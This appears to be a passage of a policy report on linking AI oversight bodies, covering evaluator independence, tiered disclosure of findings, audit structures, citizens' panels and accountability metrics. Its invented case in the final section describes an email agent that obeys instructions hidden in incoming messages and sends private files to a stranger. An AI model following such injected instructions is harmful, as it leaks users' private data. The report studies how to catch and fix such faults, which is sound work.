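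These rules deal with money better than with careers and friendships. The forum has its own independence standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is lenient about family and friends. The standard also can't stop evaluators from worrying that they won't be invited back if they write a harsh report.

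Some evidence supports this last worry. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected its process. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is good practice. But a regulator with a small staff would find comparisons between companies useful when deciding which one to examine first.

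The critics are right that closeness affects what evaluators publish, but that doesn't make their findings worthless. METR told the public that Anthropic's risk report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, which a captured evaluator would hardly have done. Industry self-policing, which the White House prefers, would be even less independent. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but they are fierce competitors. Since METR's caution came from its need for companies' goodwill, a legal right of access would probably help more than stricter rules about whom evaluators may know.

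### Four obstacles to sharing findings

Even bodies that want to share a finding may have good reasons to hold it back.

Trade secrets are the most common reason companies give for withholding information. In late November a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee could choose a second evaluator to read the full report under secure conditions and say whether its conclusions are sound. Evaluators can handle secrets with some care. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), for example, describes six levels of confidentiality, the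 strictest of which restricts information even within METR. However, a second evaluation would increase the number of people who could leak the information, and the public would still have to trust someone else's judgment.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for safety standards to rest on experts' opaque judgement. This is a good argument for publishing test results and methods, but a weaker one for publishing details of training that could help other developers speed up.

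Some results are dangerous because they show how to get around a safeguard. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks in giving evaluators access, including model theft and access that continues after the work is over. The paper, which Google supported, recommends common access tiers and controls such as time limits. The same approach could work for findings. People who can repair the fault would get the details immediately, and a public account would follow on a fixed date. But strict controls may stop an evaluator from pursuing an unexpected lead, and the fixed date may arrive before the fault is repaired.

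Fear of lawsuits discourages candour, because a fault that a company records may become evidence against it. Lawmakers have mostly tried to protect the assessors and reward companies that pass. Kalkar and colleagues note that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect independent verification organizations (IVOs) from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, and that companies verified under Connecticut's pilot can use their verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. The first measure would protect careless assessors along with candid ones, and the second could make it harder for an injured person to win. A narrower option is to reduce the penalty when a company promptly reports its own fault while leaving victims free to sue, which would make candour less risky for companies but not remove the risk.

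The last obstacle is overload: if every body sends everything to everyone, the receivers will read less of it. Each report should therefore have a severity rating and go to a named person, and staff should screen the reports, as NASA's analysts do with aviation reports. Screening costs money, and screeners will sometimes miss an important warning. A second reader could check a random sample of the low-priority reports to estimate how often this happens.

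### Giving each recipient a different version

Kalkar and colleagues would handle confidentiality by giving each recipient only what its job requires. Their proposal covers IVOs and has five tiers.

| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Full findings | The assessed company and the body that designates IVOs; also the relevant regulator or court when something needs correcting | The whole report and record, including confidential material |
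| Case-specific findings | Whoever is settling a dispute | The parts that bear on that dispute |
| Deployment- and use-relevant findings | The developer of a model and the organisation using it | What concerns each one's own system, without the other's secrets |
| Aggregate insights | Certification, validation and standards bodies, and policymakers | Anonymous patterns across many assessments, such as recurring failures |
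| Public assurance statement | Everyone | What the IVO assessed, the overall result and its limits |

The third tier would help organisations that buy AI systems, which can rarely find out how the developer built them. A school using an AI tutor could learn how well the underlying model works with its pupils without learning how the developer trained it.

The subject of a dispute would determine who handles it. If a company refuses to hand over information, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If the company disputes a finding, a panel from one or more IVOs that took no part in the original assessment would review the evidence. A protected reserve would fund the panel, and neither the companies that pay into it nor the original assessors could veto a review. When a company says it has fixed a fault, the IVO would retest the system.

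Under these tiers, a regulator sees the full report only when something needs correcting, so a company could gain time by denying that anything does. Sending the regulator every serious finding at once, marked as disputed if necessary, would be safer. The tiers also include no prompt warning to another developer whose model may have the same fault. That developer might have to wait for the anonymous patterns, although Anthropic's search in July showed how useful a prompt warning can be.

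The system would also be expensive to build, because many of the bodies in it don't exist yet.

### One central authority or many auditors?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several designs, including a single testing body and a market of many assessors. A single body would see every developer's results, so it could notice faults that recur across models. Everyone would know where to send a finding, and no company could shop around for a lenient assessor.

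But everyone would miss the problems the authority missed, and a new government could change what it looks for. Hurel and colleagues note that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received a new focus on national security in 2025. If it had been the country's only tester, there might have been nobody left to test hiring systems for discrimination.

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more open "audit ecosystem" for the EU. It distinguishes compliance audits, which check a system against a rule or standard, from oversight audits, in which researchers, journalists and civil society groups look for harm whether or not a rule covers it. Its examples of oversight audits include work on an algorithm that Rotterdam used to detect welfare fraud, which often wrongly flagged immigrants. Compliance audits alone can achieve little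 if the rule is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology says this appears to have happened with a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools.

Hartmann and colleagues define independence strictly. They call an auditor under contract to the developer a "second party", which may be tempted to please the client, and reserve "third party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. By this definition, Accenture would be a second party at Anthropic, and even METR, which charges no fee but works on terms agreed with the company, might not qualify as a third party.

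Auditors with no contract have trouble getting access. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, gives approved researchers a way to obtain data, but the AI Act has no equivalent. Hartmann and colleagues want to add one, at least for high-risk systems, and to give campaign groups and investigative journalists access to platform data. Their paper doesn't cover how a regulator's own audits would fit in, so it doesn't directly compare a network with a central authority. A network would probably duplicate some work, create more security risks and send regulators more reports than they could read.

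A compromise would have one central body handle the money and receive the findings, while many auditors do the judging. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would have companies pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would choose the IVO for each job. A company could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict or lacked qualifications, but could not pick its own. This is better than either extreme, provided that the central body doesn't insist on a single approved method, which would lead all the auditors to make the same mistakes.

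### How closely to tie citizens' panels to power

The political theorists Jonathan Kuyper and Fabio Wolkenstein argue that how closely a citizens' panel is tied to other institutions, and how much authority it has, should depend on how well representative institutions work. By this reasoning, if a parliament already listens to the public about AI and examines the companies, a panel can just advise it. If the parliament ignores a subject or listens only to the industry, the panel has a stronger claim to set the agenda and demand an answer.

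A parliament that works badly is unlikely to give a panel more power, even though it may need one most. German-speaking Belgium's parliament voted unanimously for a permanent citizens' council, but it was probably not the parliament that most needed one. It therefore makes sense to set up links between such bodies before anyone needs them.

An AI company's users elect no one to represent them, so a panel that advises the company should have a stronger right to a reply than one that advises a working parliament, even if the panel's advice doesn't bind the company.

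### Which links to require, allow and forbid

No study has compared kinds of links between AI oversight bodies, so the choices below rest on argument and on experience in other fields. They follow the rule that each body should reach its own conclusion first and then be required to share it.

| Type of link | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sending serious findings and incidents to a regulator | Require | A body able to act needs to know, even if the company disputes the finding |
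| Replying to a serious finding, with reasons | Require | The company can still disagree |
| Warning other developers about a shared fault | Require, without naming the source | The same weakness may exist elsewhere |
| Disclosing evaluators' funding, recent jobs and close personal ties | Require | Readers can judge how independent the work is |
| Embedding evaluators in a company | Allow, alongside evaluators who work from outside | Access improves the evidence, but closeness can soften the report |
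| Joint tests and common methods | Allow, if some evaluators use other methods | Results become comparable, but errors can spread |
| Citizens' panels that work with decision-makers | Allow | The right degree of closeness depends on how well the institution already listens |
| Direct payment by the assessed company | Allow with disclosure until a pooled fund exists, then forbid | Evaluators need income now, but repeat business rewards leniency |
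| A company's veto over unfavourable findings | Forbid | The public would see only the good news |
| Shares in the assessed company, or job talks with it during an assessment | Forbid | The evaluator could gain personally from a favourable result |
| Giving developers the evaluators' secret test questions | Forbid | Models could train on them, which would spoil the test |

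## Who answers for the system as a whole?

Rules about who must send a finding and who must reply define each oversight body's duties to the others, but not who is to blame when every body does its own job and the finding still leads to no action. In Australia, OpenAI told the agency that runs the Medicare portal about the break-in, and the agency checked the weakness. But the officials who could ask about other agencies didn't hear of it for nine days, and it is unclear whose job it was to tell them.

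### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a failure, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls this the problem of many hands. Blaming individuals may punish someone who could not have prevented the failure, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally excused.

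Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. AI oversight probably produces both. An evaluator can answer for a vague report and a regulator for reading it late, but perhaps nobody is responsible for the gap between their roles.

Redundant oversight also gives each body an excuse for staying silent, because it can assume that another will raise the alarm. Thompson discusses a similar excuse in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), where people say that if they hadn't done something, someone else would have. If we accept this from one person, we have to accept it from all of them, and then no one is responsible.

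Thompson's examples include the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. Several government agencies oversaw the drilling, but none had overall authority. The main agency was supposed to promote the industry as well as regulate it, and the government later split it into three agencies.

Thompson also criticises the commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. It blamed a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", without identifying who had failed to share it. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would not have known which jobs to change. An inquiry into an AI incident would be just as unhelpful if it concluded that a warning "was not escalated". He wants investigators to establish who did what, mainly so that they can separate personal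 mistakes from faults in the structure.

Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for the structure itself. They would watch how the organisations work together and change the arrangements or recommend changes. If they neglected this, we would know whom to blame, even if the next disaster had many causes. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by "creating more hands", but these people would have a precise job and no other duties to conflict with it.

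### How more overseers can make things worse

In *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance*, the political scientist Yannis Papadopoulos is less confident that overseers form a system. He points out that a parliament with strong formal powers can be a "paper tiger" if it lacks the will or ability to use them. Journalists have no formal powers but can end a career. Voters can punish politicians but may know little about what the politicians did, so they rely on journalists. Overseers therefore need each other, but they don't necessarily coordinate, and when they don't, they duplicate some work and contradict one another.

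In *Accountability and Multi-level Governance* (2010), Papadopoulos gave four reasons why networks of cooperating bodies weaken democratic accountability: outsiders can't easily see them, they lose touch with elected institutions, their membership is itself a problem, and they span several levels of government. All four seem to apply to AI oversight, where private contracts govern much of the testing and a single incident can concern a state, a federal government and the EU. The paper's subtitle, "More Accountability, Less Democracy?", could describe AI evaluation, where an evaluator may answer to its funders, clients and peers but voters can't remove anyone involved.

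Blame doesn't always disappear in a network, though. It may fall on whoever is most visible, and Kübler, Hasler and colleagues argue in *Over-blamed and over-responsibilised* that elected politicians get more than their share.

Safeguards can also pile up until nobody understands them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American agencies took on one procedure after another, each intended to make their decisions easier to review. Officials recently took three years to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. They had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks outsiders should be able to tell which official or institution is responsible for an action. This would be a good test for any new AI law, since a duty to report to a fourth agency may make it harder to tell who is responsible.

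Linking oversight bodies also raises the old question of who oversees the overseers. Thompson thinks the chain has no logical end if each level repeats the work of the one below. He prefers to give the higher body a different task. After the financial crisis, for example, the US Senate voted for a board that would not rate bonds itself but would assign a rating agency to each new asset-backed bond, so that banks couldn't shop around for the best rating. Congress dropped the idea from the final law.

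### NHS Citizen, a deliberative system built on purpose

NHS Citizen was a rare attempt to design a deliberative system; most have grown up without a designer. NHS England, a new body with an appointed board, had a legal duty to involve the public in its work on the English health service. It began developing the scheme in 2013 and later hired four small organisations to design and run it. Boswell, Dean and Smith (2019) studied the scheme in *Designing Democratic Innovations as Deliberative Systems*.

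The design had four linked parts:

- **Discover** would find out what people were already saying about the health service, online and offline.
- **Gather** was mainly a website where anyone could raise an issue and discuss it.
- **A citizens' jury**, drawn by lot, would choose the most important national issues.
- **The Assembly** would bring citizens and the board together twice a year. The board would discuss the chosen issues and explain what it had done about the previous ones.

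The designers also promised "no wrong door", meaning that staff would pass any issue outside NHS England's remit to the right part of the health service.

A test assembly in September 2014 went well, and the board agreed to continue. But Gather was not fully working yet, so NHS England's staff had picked the topics with the board's priorities in mind. The participants were volunteers, and most had been involved in health care before, according to NHS England's *From talk to action*.

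In 2015 the public set the agenda. NHS Citizen's *Learning Report* (2016) records how 129 issues became five:

| Stage | Who chose | Issues left |
|---|---|---|
| Gather website, July to September | Anyone who signed up | 129 |
| Proposals for the Assembly | Gather users | 32 |
| Check against published criteria | A panel of two, then negotiation with users | 19 |
| Online vote | 168 of the 1,458 people eligible | 10 |
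| Citizens' jury, October | Jurors | 5 |

About 200 people attended the Assembly that November. Of the 96 who gave feedback, 82% rated it good or very good. Attendees heard almost nothing afterwards. Some staff said it was hard to respond because their work followed a business plan that didn't include the issues people had raised. Funding to run the scheme stopped in December.

Boswell and his co-authors trace the collapse of NHS Citizen to the board. When the board first discussed the idea, NHS England had not yet taken up its responsibilities and had few commitments. By 2015 it had a plan to deliver, and some board members disliked being questioned in public on subjects they had not chosen. The scheme's main champion among the executives left. The designers depended on a series of short-term grants that became harder and harder to obtain, which Boswell and his colleagues call "death by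 procurement". The project was meant to make the board answer to the public, but nobody had to announce that it was over or defend the decision.

The researchers could not interview the scheme's critics inside NHS England, so this account comes mostly from people who wanted the scheme to survive. They also credit it with some success in drawing attention to mental health treatment and care for transgender patients. But although the main link worked as designed and brought the public's issues to the board, the board lost interest once they arrived. Boswell and his co-authors conclude that opening channels is not enough, and that designers should pay just as much attention to how the powerful respond to the issues they receive.

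The "no wrong door" policy had a different problem, because other parts of the health service had not commissioned NHS Citizen and had little reason to accept its referrals. An AI register set up by one regulator could easily have the same problem with regulators elsewhere.

Participants didn't see the parts as one system either. Some active Gather users resented the jury, which looked to them like strangers taking over their decisions. The designers could explain why the parts worked differently, but the people in each part judged by what they saw.

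AI companies that pay for panels and evaluators could end them just as quietly, by not renewing a contract. Committing money several years ahead, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, makes this harder. NHS England later set up another body, the NHS Assembly, which ran from 2019 to 2025. It had around 50 members, and NHS England's *The NHS Assembly* says that the organisation's own leaders appointed them.

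### Who could take responsibility?

Five kinds of body could plausibly answer for how AI oversight works as a whole. The ratings below are judgements, because no country seems to have given any body this job.

| Candidate | Powers | Independence | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's committee | Holds hearings, can often summon witnesses, and can propose laws | Separate from regulators, but divided by party | Voters |
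| Lead regulator | Demands information and may impose fines | Open to pressure from government and industry | Government, courts and legislature |
| Audit office | Examines public bodies and publishes results, but usually can't enforce them | Strong | Legislature |
| Body that licenses evaluators | Can suspend an evaluator, but not a regulator or developer | Depends on who appoints and funds it | Whoever the law names |
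| Standing citizens' panel | Asks questions and publishes answers | Strong, if someone else controls its budget | Nobody, formally |

A lead regulator has the most useful powers, but if it ignored a finding, it would have to investigate itself. In the United States, it would also be less independent than it once would have been. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old arrangement that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo argues that this makes it clearer that the president is responsible, but sacrifices expertise. An agency head may also hesitate to publish a finding that the president won't like.

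The body that licenses evaluators would know a lot about their work. Kalkar and colleagues want it to inspect a random sample of assessments, along with high-stakes ones and any that attract credible complaints. It could then order corrections or stop giving an evaluator new work. These powers address bad findings, but the licensing body has no power over a company or regulator that fails to respond to a good one.

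The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill wanted a citizens' council to advise on offshore drilling. Thompson supports the idea because experts and regulators often come from the same circles as the industry. An earlier federal panel had suggested that such councils have 10 to 20 members, including unorganised local residents, with professional staff and non-voting officials. Such a council could notice that nobody is testing for a harm its members care about, but it would struggle to trace a technical finding through four organisations.

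The best choice is probably an audit office that reports to a named committee of the legislature. The regulator would be responsible for each finding, and the audit office for checking whether findings reach the people they are meant for. This follows Thompson's advice to give the higher body a different task. The committee would hold hearings on the results but leave the investigation to the auditors, since Thompson blames the weaknesses of the 11 September commission partly on its political make-up. The committee would itself answer to voters, who can remove its members.

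This arrangement also has weaknesses. Audit offices mostly examine public bodies, so a new law would have to let them see how companies handled findings. Auditors would need AI expertise, and Thompson warns that overseers often get their best knowledge from friends inside the organisation, which makes them less independent. No single audit office could cover California, Washington and Brussels, so several would have to share their findings.

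### Why people need a way to object

Even a good audit office would check only whether the system does what its designers intended. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public also needs ways to challenge decisions, because consultation is not enough. A company that runs a consultation may leave out anything that threatens its business, and a majority may fail to recognise a harm that falls on a small group.

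General-purpose AI makes this worse, because people keep finding new uses for it. A panel chosen today can't include everyone next year's uses will affect. Those people need a way to object later, and a company that expects objections has more reason to listen from the start.

Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for this. People must be able to organise, since few individuals have the time or knowledge to take on an AI company. Power must be divided, so that a company doesn't judge complaints against itself. People also need information from sources the company doesn't control. Cohen and Suzor don't expect every protest to go through official channels, and mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars.

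Someone still has to decide who may object. Papadopoulos describes two grounds for holding decision-makers to account: having given them their power, or being affected by what they do. The public has not given AI companies their power, so most objectors would have to prove that the companies' actions affect them, which is often hard. It would be fairer to let organisations object on behalf of the people they represent.

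An open right to object could also swamp a regulator, and rival companies might abuse it. A reasonable limit would be to reopen a closed finding only if the objector has new evidence or can show that the company's answer did not address the finding.

### An invented finding, from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator tests an AI agent that manages people's email. In 1,000 trials with instructions hidden in incoming messages, the agent follows them 80 times and sends private files to a stranger. If users had to approve every outgoing message, the number of failures would fall to five. But some people rely on the agent because they have difficulty using a keyboard, and constant approvals would make it nearly useless to them. Requiring approval only for attachments and new recipients would leave 20 failures.

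The case, the numbers and the dates are an illustration. Each step borrows from something that already exists.

| Step | What happens | Existing practice | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: record | The evaluator logs the finding in a shared register, with the version tested and the evidence. The public sees only that a serious finding exists | The NTSB's public database, with tiered disclosure | The evaluator's contract forbids it |
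| Day 1: delivery | The register's staff send the details to named people at the company and the regulator, and warn other developers without naming the source | Illinois's two recipients for incident reports; NASA's safety alerts | The people who read the message don't pass it on quickly, as happened in Australia |
| Day 15: answer | The company accepts the finding and requires approval for every message until there is a decision. The evaluator grades the answer | Coroners' reply deadline; the NTSB's grades | The company disputes the test and changes nothing |
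| Day 45: public panel | People chosen by lot hear from the evaluator, the company and disabled users. They prefer the lighter rule, provided that users can approve by voice | The citizens' panels in German-speaking Belgium | The company frames the question, or the panel hears from the wrong people |
| Day 55: decision | The regulator accepts the lighter rule and publishes its reasons | The EU AI Office's powers over providers | The regulator lacks the power, or ministers lean on it |
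| Day 70: retest | A different evaluator finds 22 failures in 1,000 trials of the version on sale | Repeated audits of Facebook's advertisements | The company has already replaced that version |
| Day 75: report back | The regulator tells the evaluator and the panel what changed, and the audit office adds the case to its records | GAO's tracking of its recommendations | Nobody reports back, as after NHS Citizen's Assembly |

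The deadline for an answer is much shorter than the 56 days coroners allow because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, leading AI companies average about two months between model releases. By the end of a 56-day limit, the company might be about to retire the model in question.

The evaluator can measure how often the agent fails but cannot decide how much inconvenience to accept for more safety, so this finding goes to a panel. Most findings wouldn't need to. If a safeguard is broken, a month of public discussion only delays the repair. The regulator should decide which findings involve a real conflict of values, because a company could use the panel to delay repairs. The panel should be able to ask for a case that the regulator has withheld.

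The panel also only gives advice, so the regulator remains responsible for the decision. If the regulator had chosen the stricter rule, it would have owed the panel an explanation. The case could reopen if, for example, a group representing small businesses showed that the same trick works through calendar invitations, which the evaluator had not tested.

The later steps are no use if the developer can stop the evaluator from logging the finding, so the evaluator's right to log it would have to come from law, or at least from a contract the developer can't change on its own.

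### Measuring the whole system

An audit office could publish a few figures every year:

- the share of serious findings that companies answered on time
- the share of answers that the evaluator accepted as dealing with the point
- the median time from recording a finding to a successful retest
- the share of repairs that failed the retest
- the number of overdue findings with no named person responsible
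- the share of closed findings that someone successfully reopened

Auditors should count missing answers when they calculate the share answered on time. If 100 answers fall due in a year and companies send 60, 48 of them on time, the share is 48%. Companies could make it look like 80% by leaving out the 40 they never sent. Auditors should also publish the number of findings beside every percentage, because a perfect score on three findings may only mean that evaluators have stopped reporting.

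Companies could still improve their scores by sending quick, empty answers, which is why the evaluator's grade belongs on the list. Evaluators who want to be invited back may grade too generously, so a second evaluator should regrade a random sample.

None of these figures covers findings that get lost before they reach the register. Auditors could estimate these losses with a method from forensic laboratories, which mix simulated cases into normal work without telling staff which ones are simulated. Kalkar and colleagues recommend this method for testing evaluators. An audit office could plant a harmless fault in a test system, or send an invented warning to a company's public inbox, and time how long the news takes to reach someone who can act. The office would have to reveal the test before anyone withdrew a product or alarmed the public. If 12 of 20 planted warnings reached the right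 person, the office could roughly estimate what share of real warnings get lost.
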